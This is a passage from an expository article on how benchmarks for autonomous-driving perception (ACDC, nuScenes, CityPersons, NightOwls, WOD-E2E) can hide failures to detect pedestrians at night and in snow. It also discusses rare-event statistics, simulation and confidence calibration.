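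Annotators labelled each ACDC image in two stages. In the first, they saw only the adverse-condition image and left blank every pixel they could not assign to one class with certainty. In the second, they filled in blank pixels and corrected mistakes using a clear daylight picture of the same place and the video the adverse image came from. In one snowy image, for example, they could not identify an area at the lower right until the daylight picture showed that it was road. They left blank any pixel that was still unclear after the second stage, and ACDC excludes those pixels from both training and scoring.

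Where a pixel's label changed between the two stages, the team marked the pixel as invalid, meaning its content was unidentifiable or misleading in the image alone. These pixels form the invalid mask, a black-and-white map of where a human could not have labelled the image correctly without help. ACDC's ordinary scores include these regions, so a network has to guess their content, whereas most datasets leave such regions out or accept the annotator's guess.

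This procedure works better for streets than for people. The daylight picture shows the sidewalk, but a pedestrian who stood there at night was gone by the time the team returned. Only the video can help the annotator find that person, for instance if a headlight lit them a second later. Someone who stays in the dark throughout the video is missing from the ground truth.

Sakaridis and colleagues also tested a score that uses the confidence a network outputs for each pixel and counts low confidence as correct if the pixel is invalid. To find out how much a network could gain, they replaced its confidence with the true invalid mask. The table compares the result with ordinary mIoU for networks trained on the relevant condition.

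| Network | Night, ordinary | Night, true mask | Snow, ordinary | Snow, true mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | 52.2 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 59.2 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 72.0 |

The mask raises night scores by 8 to 9 points but snow scores by only about 1.5, so the treatment of unidentifiable regions matters far more at night. A dataset that left these regions out would probably also produce higher night scores than ACDC does, but the increase would differ because excluding a pixel is not the same as counting it as correct.

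nuScenes annotators could use lidar as well as camera images, which helps at night. But they labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. In falling snow, flakes block some of the laser light, so under the same rule a distant pedestrian could disappear from the ground truth in exactly the weather that makes them hard to detect.

### Which objects count

A benchmark may leave even a correctly labelled object out of its score. The table lists the rules for nuScenes, taken from *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026), and for two pedestrian benchmarks, taken from *Pedestrian Detection by Exemplar-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2021).

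| Benchmark | Objects that count |
| --- | --- |
| nuScenes | Vehicles within 50 m, pedestrians and two-wheelers within 40 m, cones and barriers within 30 m, all with at least one lidar or radar point |
| CityPersons, "reasonable" | Pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible |
| NightOwls, "reasonable" | Pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with nothing in front of them |
| NightOwls, "all" | Pedestrians at least 20 pixels tall |

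There are good reasons for such limits. Two annotators may disagree about whether a 10-pixel smudge is a person, so a score that depends on such cases would be partly noise. *Far3Det* (2022), a paper on detecting distant objects, suggests that nuScenes has its distance limits because lidar may return no points from a small, faraway object.

Still, a car may need to see further than 40 metres. By Feifel and colleagues' formula for slippery roads, a car that detects a pedestrian at 40 metres can stop in time if it is travelling at up to about 46 km/h. On a dry road, with half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the limit is about 73 km/h. At higher speeds, the nuScenes score leaves out the detections that matter most. *Far3Det* extended the range to 80 metres for every class, and another driving benchmark, Argoverse, scores detections up to 150 metres away, according to its *3D Object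 Detection* documentation.

The nuScenes team also reduced its 23 labelled classes to 10 for the detection benchmark by merging similar ones and dropping those with fewer than 10,000 labels. The dropped classes include wheelchairs, strollers, animals, debris and ambulances, so a detector that misses every wheelchair loses no points. Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that a detector even loses points for correctly detecting a police vehicle, because the benchmark counts the detection as a false alarm. All eight detectors that Li and colleagues compared missed children more often than adults, but the nuScenes score cannot show such a gap because it counts both as pedestrians.

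The same rules often apply in training. MMDetection3D, a software toolkit for building 3D detectors, generally treats a box as valid only if it contains a lidar or radar point. Caesar and colleagues trained their camera detector OFT without any objects less than 40% visible. Such training omits some of the cases that the benchmark also excludes.

Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset, which Lin and colleagues call the most important. Their comparison on CityPersons, which includes their own method, EGCL, also gives log-average miss rates for heavily hidden pedestrians, who are 20% to 65% visible.

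| Detector | Reasonable | Heavily hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case | 11.0 | 50.3 |
| EGCL | 11.5 | 50.0 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 43.8 |
| CrowdDet | 12.1 | 40.0 |

In this table, the detectors with lower miss rates on reasonable pedestrians have higher miss rates on hidden ones. Case and EGCL use a different base network from the other two, which may explain part of the pattern. But someone who chose a detector by the first column would get the worst one for detecting a person stepping out from behind a parked car. On NightOwls, EGCL's miss rate is 15.9% for reasonable pedestrians, 50.4% for partly hidden ones and 28.7% for all pedestrians at least 20 pixels tall.

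The subset also influences how researchers design a detector. EGCL compares each candidate box with a stored collection of example pedestrians. When Lin and colleagues raised the share of partly hidden examples from 40% to 57%, the miss rate for reasonable and heavily hidden pedestrians together fell from 27.9% to 27.2%, but the miss rate for reasonable ones alone rose from 11.5% to 12.2%. The scores they use to compare EGCL with other methods match the 40% version. That version makes sense for the leaderboard, but perhaps not for a car, which also has to detect heavily hidden pedestrians.

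### What averaging does

An invented example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, with 90% appearing by day, 8% on nights without snow and 2% on snowy nights.

| Group | Pedestrians | Recall | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 9,000 | 98% | 180 |
| Night | 800 | 85% | 120 |
| Snowy night | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 96% | 400 |

The detector has an overall recall of 96%, but it misses half of the pedestrians on snowy nights. Snowy nights account for 2% of all pedestrians and a quarter of those missed.

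Overall recall is a weighted average,

R = Σ w_g · r_g,

where r_g is the recall in group g and w_g is that group's share of the test set. The shares describe the dataset, not the road. On a winter evening route where half of the pedestrians appear on clear nights and half in snow, the same detector has a recall of 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5%. A buyer who knows only the 96% cannot calculate this.

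A second detector might find 99% of pedestrians by day, 85% at night and 10% on snowy nights. It misses 90 + 120 + 180 = 390 people, so its overall recall is 96.1% and it ranks above the first. A developer who wants a higher score has little reason to work on snow, because halving the first detector's daytime misses adds 0.9 points to its overall recall, while halving its misses on snowy nights adds only 0.5.

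Averages over classes can also hide large differences. PointPillars and MonoDIS have almost the same mAP on nuScenes, but the AP scores that Caesar and colleagues report for each class differ widely between the two.

| Class | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |

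PointPillars detects almost no bicycles, and MonoDIS is much worse than PointPillars at detecting pedestrians. The nuScenes mean average precision (mAP) can hide such weaknesses because it weights ten object classes equally, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. If a detector's average precision for pedestrians fell by 20 points at night and nothing else changed, its mAP would fall by 2 points and its nuScenes detection score, half of which is mAP, would fall by 1.

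AP also covers confidence thresholds that no car would use. Deniz and Koçyiğit built a detector from SAM3, a general segmentation model that finds objects by name. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the number of boxes on the nuScenes validation set from 143,012 to 277,291. The set has only about 122,000 scored objects, so at least 155,000 of those boxes must be false alarms or duplicates, or lie outside the scoring limits. Even so, mAP rose by 0.031 and AP for pedestrians by 0.067.

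A detector can also have a low AP even when it finds most objects. SAM3 found and correctly named 84% of the objects within range, but the best version of the system without any human-labelled 3D boxes had an mAP of only 0.298. Much of the loss came from inaccurate positions, confused classes and badly ordered confidence scores. mAP does not separate these errors from missed objects, even though a car could still brake for a pedestrian whose box is a metre off but not for one it has not detected.

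### Frames and encounters

Most benchmarks count objects in single frames, but whether a car crashes depends on the whole encounter. If ten pedestrians each appear in 20 frames, a detector with a frame recall of 90% misses 20 of the 200 appearances. It may miss each pedestrian in two frames, which are gaps that tracking software can easily fill, or it may detect nine of them in every frame and never detect the tenth.

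How often the second outcome occurs depends on whether misses cluster. Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and that after a miss it has a probability s of missing the same person again in the next frame. The chance of missing someone in all of n frames is then

P = 0.1 · s^(n−1).

For 10 frames, or one second at 10 frames per second, this gives the following results.

| Probability that a miss continues | Chance of missing all 10 frames |
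| --- | --- |
| 10% (independent misses) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 90% | 1 in 26 |
| 99% | 1 in 11 |

Frame recall is 90% in every row.

Misses probably cluster in consecutive frames more in the dark. Photon noise changes from frame to frame, so on its own it would produce scattered misses. But the blurred outlines and low contrast that Yao and colleagues describe last as long as the coat, the black wall behind it and the lighting stay the same. A network gives nearly the same output for nearly the same image, so if it has not learned to recognise a faint pair of legs below an invisible upper body, additional frames don't help much.

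The detector will often find the pedestrian as the car gets closer, but perhaps too late. Suppose it first detects them at 34 metres, half the stopping distance in the earlier night example, and in every frame after that. The pedestrian is 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, so a benchmark that excludes pedestrians shorter than 50 pixels ignores all the earlier frames. The detector's recall for this encounter is therefore 100%, even though the car cannot stop in time.

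Many datasets cannot reveal such a sequence. BDD100K's detection set has boxes for only one frame per video. ACDC's images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so few people appear in more than one. nuScenes has 20-second scenes labelled every half second, which makes encounters measurable, although a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between labelled frames.

Counting frames also gives slow encounters more weight. If a nuScenes car waits at a junction for 20 seconds with five pedestrians in view, those pedestrians contribute about 200 labels, while someone who steps into the road and is in view for two seconds contributes about four. Most of the data comes from intersections, so this imbalance could be considerable.

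Two tracking measures from Caesar and colleagues come closer to what a car needs. One is the longest gap in tracking. The other, track initialisation duration, is the time from an object's first appearance until the system first detects it. If the system never tracks an object, both measures equal the whole time the object was present.

But the benchmark averages both measures over all objects. If one system takes 2 seconds to detect each of ten pedestrians, its average initialisation time is 2 seconds. If another detects nine immediately but never detects the tenth, who is in view for 20 seconds, its average is also 2 seconds. The share of encounters in which detection came too late for the car to stop would distinguish the two systems.

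### What headline figures are good for

Headline figures let readers compare methods from different laboratories, because everyone runs the same test under the same rules, often with hidden labels. A single number also leaves researchers less room to pick whichever condition favours their method.

The main defence of benchmark accuracy, though, is that in many image-recognition tests, networks that do better on ordinary images also do better on images from other sources. If this holds for driving, a clear-weather leaderboard is an easy way to find the best detector for use at night.

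Some results on night driving support this. Across the eight pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the daytime and nighttime miss rates for adults have a correlation of 0.98. Across Mahin and colleagues' five detectors, the correlation between mAP in clear weather and at night is also 0.98.

However, both correlations depend heavily on large differences between groups of detectors. Li and colleagues tested four general-purpose detectors, which did well both by day and at night, and four specialised ones, which did badly in both. Among the specialised detectors, the correlation is about 0.6, and the best by day, ALFNet, ranks third of four at night. Without DETR, which had probably not finished training, the correlation for Mahin and colleagues' detectors falls to about 0.8. Four detectors are too few to measure a correlation accurately, but a clear-weather score seems to separate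 good detectors from bad ones better than it ranks similar ones. Leaderboards mostly compare similar ones. Among the day-trained segmentation networks tested on ACDC, the clear-weather ranking was even reversed.

Different sensors weaken the relationship further. PointPillars and MonoDIS have almost equal mAP, but if each lost as much at night on the test set as in the validation results, PointPillars would keep about 19.5 points and MonoDIS about 12.8. (This is only a rough comparison, since the night results for MonoDIS come from a different version of it.)

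Even a perfect correlation would only show which detector is better, not whether it is good enough. YOLO11m had the highest mAP of Mahin and colleagues' detectors in both conditions, but it found only 36% of the labelled people at night. Headline figures are reasonable for choosing which methods to study further, but a poor basis for deciding whether a car can drive safely after dark.

### Reporting the hard cases separately

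The simplest improvement is to publish the score for each condition beside the average. This takes little work, because it needs one label per recording rather than new labels for every object. ACDC already has separate results for fog, night, rain and snow, and nuScenes has a written description of every scene. Combinations of conditions need their own scores, since the score for a snowy night can't be worked out from separate scores for night and snow. Readers can also use these scores to calculate an average weighted by how often each condition occurs on their own route.

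A worst-group score is the lowest score in any of these conditions. The two invented detectors have overall recalls of 96.0% and 96.1%, but their worst-group scores are 50% and 10%, which reverses their ranking. A developer can raise this score only by improving the detector in its weakest condition. However, the score depends on how researchers divide the data, and a very small group can have a bad score by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before testing and state how many people and separate encounters each contains.

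Researchers should also measure recall at the same confidence threshold in every condition, because AP and a separate threshold for night images would both hide the effect of falling confidence.

Benchmarks should count the objects they ignore, again by condition. Suppose a benchmark scores a detector on 200 pedestrians at night and excludes another 100 as too small or too hidden. If the detector finds 170 of the 200, the published recall is 85%. Recall over all 300 could be anywhere from 57% (170/300), if the detector found none of the excluded pedestrians, to 90% (270/300), if it found them all. A wide range is a sign that the score depends on the exclusion rules. For segmentation, the equivalent of counting ignored objects is measuring the share of pixels that annotators left blank or marked as invalid.

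If a dataset has labelled video, researchers can report misses per encounter. They calculate how far away the car must detect a pedestrian to stop, given its speed and the road's grip, then count the encounters in which the tracker had no stable detection by that point. In the example with ten pedestrians and a frame recall of 90%, the count would be 0 in 10 if the misses were brief and scattered, and 1 in 10 if the detector never found one of the pedestrians. This measure needs longer labelled recordings than most datasets have, and it depends on the tracker and on assumptions about braking.

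## Why rare combinations escape any test set

A dataset can have a separate score for snowy nights only if it contains enough recordings of them, and ACDC contains none. Each added condition makes examples rarer. The invented shares of pedestrian encounters in this table illustrate how quickly this happens.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Share with all conditions so far | Expected in 100,000 encounters |
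| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | 20% | 20% | 20,000 |
| Falling snow | 3% | 0.6% | 600 |
| Dirty lens | 5% | 0.03% | 30 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 20% | 0.006% | 6 |
| Dark clothes | 40% | 0.0024% | 2.4 |

Each of the five conditions appears in at least 3,000 of the 100,000 encounters, so engineers can study it thoroughly. All five appear together in only two or three. A test set of 10,000 encounters would have a 79% chance of not containing the full combination.

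Multiplying the shares assumes that the conditions are independent, which they are not. Snow brings slush and salt, so lenses get dirtier. If half of all lenses were dirty on snowy nights, instead of 5%, the full combination would be ten times as common. But fewer people walk in snowstorms, which makes the combination rarer.

The missing combinations matter because a network that copes with each condition alone may fail when they occur together, since conditions can make each other worse. Suppose a film of dirt on the lens blocks half of the light. In daylight, a pixel collects 2,500 electrons instead of 5,000, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 71 to 50, which hardly matters. At night, the dark coat at 75 metres from the earlier example yields 5 electrons instead of 10, and the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.3. Testing the dirty lens by day and the clean lens at night would not reveal this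 problem.

### Rare conditions and rare events

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. It includes both rare conditions and rare objects or events, and the conditions are easier to record. Snow at night lasts for hours, affects every object in view and is forecast, so a team can go out and record it. A moose on the road, or a person who has fallen in front of a bus, is there for a few seconds and nobody can schedule it. A week of driving in Lapland in January might bring hundreds of encounters with pedestrians in snow and darkness, but perhaps none with someone lying in the road.

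Situations that are common on the street can also be rare in the data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it seems to a person. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives the example of a light haze that makes perception fail on a day that someone sorting images by weather might well label as clear.

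Ordinary things can also form an unfamiliar combination. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a detector that misses a person next to a light pole and another person in front of a dark vehicle. Poles, people and dark vehicles are all common in street datasets, so counting each class would not reveal the gap.

### Whether fixing known failures is enough

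Developers usually test a car, find a failure, fix it and continue testing. Koopman's slides use a simple calculation to show why this may not work. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and tests each for a billion miles. He estimates that this is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
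| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

Suppose two cars each meet about 1,000 surprises during a test. The first car's surprises are repeats of the same 100 problems, and fixing those removes nearly all of the danger. The second car can meet 100,000 different problems, so almost every surprise is new. Fixing the 1,000 it met leaves about 99,000, and the average distance between surprises rises by only about 1%.

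In the slides, Koopman puts a question mark after the idea that real roads resemble the second case. In his later essay, he accepts the idea, calling the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes and doubting that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. A developer can check which case applies to a particular car by counting repeated failures. If most failures in the latest month of testing resemble earlier ones, there are probably few kinds of failure. If most are new, there are many more kinds that nobody has seen.

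The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, defends this assumption by arguing that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary, and that fixing one combination does not fix the others. Ten conditions that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million.

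But a neural network does not have to learn each combination separately. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on 400 fog images, its score in snow rose by 17 points, although part of that gain came from learning the camera and streets rather than the weather. Fixes for weather and darkness therefore seem to carry over to related conditions, so this part of the long tail contains fewer separate problems than the number of combinations suggests. They probably help much less with unusual objects, such as a moose, that do not appear in the training images.

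A fix can also fail to solve the problem it was meant for. Koopman's essay cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that networks that turn camera images directly into driving actions are harder to correct. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, concludes that a car also needs a way to detect when it faces a surprise.

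### How many encounters it takes

Suppose a perception system has a true miss rate of p, where a miss means that the system does not detect the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

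By the statistical rule of three, a system that goes 100 encounters without a miss could still have a true miss rate of 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and more if there are any misses.

| Misses observed | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show less than 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
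| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |

Even a good system can fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the permitted rate, it still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 3,000 pedestrians.

These 3,000 encounters must all occur in the situation of interest, but most encounters in random driving don't. If the situation makes up 0.03% of encounters, like the snowy night with a dirty lens in the invented city, a fleet needs 3,000 / 0.0003 = 10 million encounters to collect 3,000 of them. It needs 125 million to collect 3,000 in which all five conditions occur at once.

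The encounters also have to be independent, but 50 pedestrians in one storm share the same streets, snow and dirty lens. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 60 nights with 50 each, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 500 independent encounters and raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Recording on 60 more nights would lower that bound far more than recording for longer on the same nights.

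Small samples leave recall uncertain even when the system fails often. The night set of Mahin and colleagues has 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found 5, so the 95% interval for its truck recall runs from about 10% to 43%. For the 829 people in the same images, a recall of 36% is uncertain by only about 3 points either way, or somewhat more because many of them appear in the same scenes.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to miles. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

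Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so demonstrating their safety takes more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles to within 20%. If the fleet were actually 20% safer than human drivers, they calculate that it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all.

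Testing for more frequent events takes far fewer miles. Injuries require 3.9 million and reported crashes 1.6 million, compared with 275 million for deaths. Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015, but fleets have grown since, so the two shorter distances are now feasible.

These figures are all averages over every kind of road and weather. If 0.6% of miles were on snowy nights, a fleet would need about 46 billion miles of ordinary driving to collect 275 million snowy-night miles. The required number would be somewhat lower if human drivers also do worse on such nights, because the benchmark would be easier to meet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as accelerated and virtual testing, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot studies. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

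### Searching recorded drives

A company with a large fleet can search its recordings for difficult scenes instead of labelling a random sample. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Waymo searched its logs with rules and a multimodal language model, using labels its software had already produced for objects, their paths and the map. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it found, which left 0.03% of the original miles.

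The 0.03% is a share of miles, not encounters, and it covers all long-tail scenes together. Xu and colleagues sort these scenes into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, vehicles cutting in, debris, special vehicles, a "spotlight" group of hand-picked challenges, and others. No category is for snow, rain or night. Weather appears once in the published search rules, as one reason a pedestrian may be hard to see, along with being hidden by something. The rules also include flooded roads, and one of the example scenes has snow, so bad weather is present but has no separate score.

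The search can miss objects that are hard to see at night. If the fleet's software never detected a pedestrian in a dark coat, it produced no label for a search rule to find. Lidar reduces this problem because it works in the dark. The language model can search for objects by name, but only if they are visible in the image. Reviewers then start the evaluation when the critical event first becomes visible in the camera images, so it leaves out the seconds in which a better sensor could have detected the pedestrian before a human could see them.

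The 30% acceptance rate measures how many of the selected scenes were good, but not how many good scenes the search missed. Checking the rejected recordings for them would take a lot of work. If reviewers watched 3,000 randomly chosen rejected clips and found no long-tail scenes, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the rejected material could still be long-tail, which is about as much material as the search kept.

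WOD-E2E also scores driving rather than detection. It is meant for end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. For each scene, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a network's path is compared with each of them 3 and 5 seconds ahead. If it is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's rating s. Otherwise it gets

s × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. The Rater Feedback Score takes the best result over the three paths, averages it over the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4. At 40 km/h or more, the allowed distance 5 seconds ahead is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. A path 2 metres to the side of one rated 10 would therefore score 10 × 0.1^(2/1.8 − 1) ≈ 7.7 at that moment.

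This score allows for several good responses, such as swerving or braking, but it is a poor measure of whether a car saw a pedestrian in time. A path that runs 4 metres further than the best-rated one at both times gets full marks, even if the pedestrian was standing within those 4 metres. Raters also deduct only 2 points for a safety violation under the published rules, so a path with no other fault could still be rated 8. Because the dataset has no object labels, researchers cannot use it to calculate recall directly.

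*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of two newer datasets with more focus on visibility, contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from the company Motional and includes "perception degradation" as a scene type. A vision-language model rated the difficulty of each recording from the front camera, and experts confirmed 81.72% of those it rated 5 or higher out of 10. Huang and colleagues kept a scene only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for instance by braking or yielding. This rule excludes scenery that doesn't affect driving, but it also tends to exclude scenes in which the car drove past a person in the dark without reacting, which is the kind of failure a test of night perception should find.

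In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual scenarios over two years, including some at night and in bad weather. They argue that the bottleneck in automated driving has long been decision-making in rare situations, not perception. In their main experiment, the actions that driving models described in words did not match the paths they planned in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. That is a serious problem with decisions, but it does not show that perception is solved. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested clearly have a perception problem at night, although a robotaxi with lidar may not.

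Searching recorded drives finds scenes with real snow, darkness and sensor noise, so developers don't have to show that the images match real conditions. But the search deliberately collects difficult scenes, so the resulting set doesn't preserve how often each kind occurred. Developers who want to estimate risk must therefore record those frequencies from the original logs.

### Adding snow or noise to existing images

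In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs altered with 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, but not night. Researchers have since applied similar corruptions to driving images to test detectors rather than train them.

The method needs no new labels, and it allows an exact comparison because the same pedestrian appears in the clean and the corrupted image. It can also produce any number of combinations. Fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, and a computer can apply all of them to every image overnight. Corruptions are therefore good for finding brittle networks. Koopman's slides describe such experiments, in which blur, defocus and haze all caused significant problems.

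Artificial image corruptions cannot reproduce much of what snow and darkness do to a scene. Adding white specks to a finished picture does not bury the kerb, cover the cars or change the camera's exposure. Darkening a daytime image is even less realistic, because it reduces signal and noise by the same factor. A daylight pixel with 5,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 71, and dividing its value by 500 leaves the ratio at 71. A camera that collected only 10 electrons would have a ratio of 2.3. Even with the right noise added, the darkened image would still have daylight shadows and no headlights.

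There is only weak evidence that scores on artificially corrupted images predict accuracy in real weather. On ACDC, training on artificial fog brought little benefit in real fog, which suggests that the two affect a network quite differently. A better check would run the same detectors on artificial and real snow, recorded with the same camera, and compare both how the detectors rank and how much accuracy they lose. Until a test set of corrupted images passes such a check, a detector that scores badly on it is worth investigating, but a good score doesn't prove that the detector works in snow.

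### Simulation

A driving simulator can create situations that would be dangerous on a road and repeat them exactly. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, so braking late leads to a collision. WOD-E2E, by contrast, compares planned paths with a fixed recording. Xu and colleagues chose this because realistic simulation of the sensors would have taken too much computing time. The two kinds of test can give quite different results. Wagner and colleagues compared two measures of planned paths with closed-loop driving scores. Their own score, which allows several good manoeuvres, had a correlation of 0.59. The ordinary measure, distance from a recorded path, had a correlation of −0.45 (negative because a smaller distance is better).

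Simulation can also overcome rarity through importance sampling. The simulator draws dangerous situations at a frequency q, higher than their natural frequency p, and multiplies each resulting crash by p/q. If a snowy night with a dirty lens makes up 0.03% of encounters and the simulator draws it 30% of the time, each crash in that situation counts as 1/1,000. Ten thousand simulated encounters then include 3,000 with snow, darkness and a dirty lens, instead of 3. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) uses a version that learns where crashes happen as it runs. In tests of a complete driving system, including its neural networks, on a highway scenario, this version needed 2 to 20 times less computation than plain random sampling.

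But the sampling covers only situations that the simulator can generate. If its traffic model contains no fallen pedestrians, sampling can't show how the car reacts to one. More runs also make the estimate more precise only for the simulated world. If the simulated snowflakes are too transparent, even a million runs won't show how the car performs in real snow.

In what Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the "pesticide paradox", engineers who rerun the same simulations and fix every bug they find end up with a system that is free only of the bugs those simulations can reveal. A slightly different situation may still cause a failure.

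Many simulators do not test perception at all. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities into 4,244 simulated scenes, covering places and layouts that company fleets rarely record. To check the scenes, they replayed the human driver's path through each one and kept the 2,201 in which that path scored above 90. The planners they tested received the correct positions of all objects, but the best scored only 57.5, and purely learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7. This supports the view of Wagner and colleagues that decisions are a problem in their own right, but it cannot show what would happen if snow covered the traffic cones.

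Ghosh and colleagues also used depth from their reconstructions to render more realistic camera views, improving measures of visual quality by up to 19%. This could eventually help simulate cameras from dashcam videos. Visual quality alone is not enough, though. The enhanced night images in DarkDriving looked better by some measures but made detection worse.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested only on simulated snow, so their results do not show how well the simulation matches real snow. Researchers could check this directly with *Boreas* by simulating snow on one of its clear drives and comparing the detector's misses with those on a real snowy drive along the same route.

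### Staged tests

On a test track, engineers use the real car and camera in real darkness. Mcity (2019), a test centre at the University of Michigan, proposed testing three things: the situations behind the most common crashes, basic driving competence, and corner cases that push the vehicle to its limits. Koopman's slides describe closed-course testing as safer than testing on public roads but expensive and hard to scale. Koopman also objects that track tests, like simulation, cover only what somebody has thought of.

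A test track has less variety than a city, so results from a track may not carry over to city roads. The enhancement method LightTheNight, for example, made detection worse on the DarkDriving test field but better on public roads in nuScenes, though with a different detector and after training on nuScenes images. Snow is also harder to stage than darkness, because a team has to wait for it or make it, and artificial snow may differ from natural snow in the size and wetness of its flakes.

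Staged tests are most useful for combinations that engineers already suspect. On one snowy night, a team can spray slush on the lens, dress a dummy in black, park a van partly in front of it and drive toward it 20 times. Random driving in the invented city would take more than 800,000 encounters to produce 20 such examples. If the car detects the dummy every time, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% under the upper-bound rule, and this result applies only to this dummy, this van and this kind of snow. But if the true miss rate is 30%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 runs is over 99.9%.

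## Whether the system knows that it cannot see

A perception system that misses most pedestrians in the dark is less dangerous if the car detects the problem and slows down. In the earlier example, the camera first detects the pedestrian in the dark coat at 34 metres. The car needs 69 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only 34 from 67 km/h, with the same half-second delay and the same brakes. If the system could detect that its range had shrunk to 34 metres, it could keep the car to the lower speed and still stop in time.

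AP and mIoU do not measure whether a system knows that it cannot see. They compare the output with the labels, so a warning does not raise the score. Two systems that each find 36% of the people on a dark street have the same recall, even if one slows the car because its images are too dark and the other continues at full speed.

### Confidence and calibration

Networks already output a number that might serve as a warning. In a segmentation network, the confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the raw score z of each class into a positive number, so that the numbers for all classes add up to 1:

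p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), with the sum over all classes j.

If the raw scores for one pixel are 3 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for person, their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Softmax therefore gives 84% for road, 11% for sidewalk and 4% for person, and the network labels the pixel road with 84% confidence.

Softmax divides 100% among the classes whatever the image shows, and there is no class for "cannot tell". A black patch might produce equal raw scores for all three classes, and the resulting 33% confidence would be a useful signal. But if most of the dark, smooth patches in the training images were road, the network may well output "road" with 95% confidence for a patch that hides a person.

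Many detectors, including recent versions of YOLO, convert each class's score to a confidence separately, so the confidences need not add up to 1. Whether or not they do, a confidence is only useful as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that boxes with a confidence of 80% are correct about 80% of the time.

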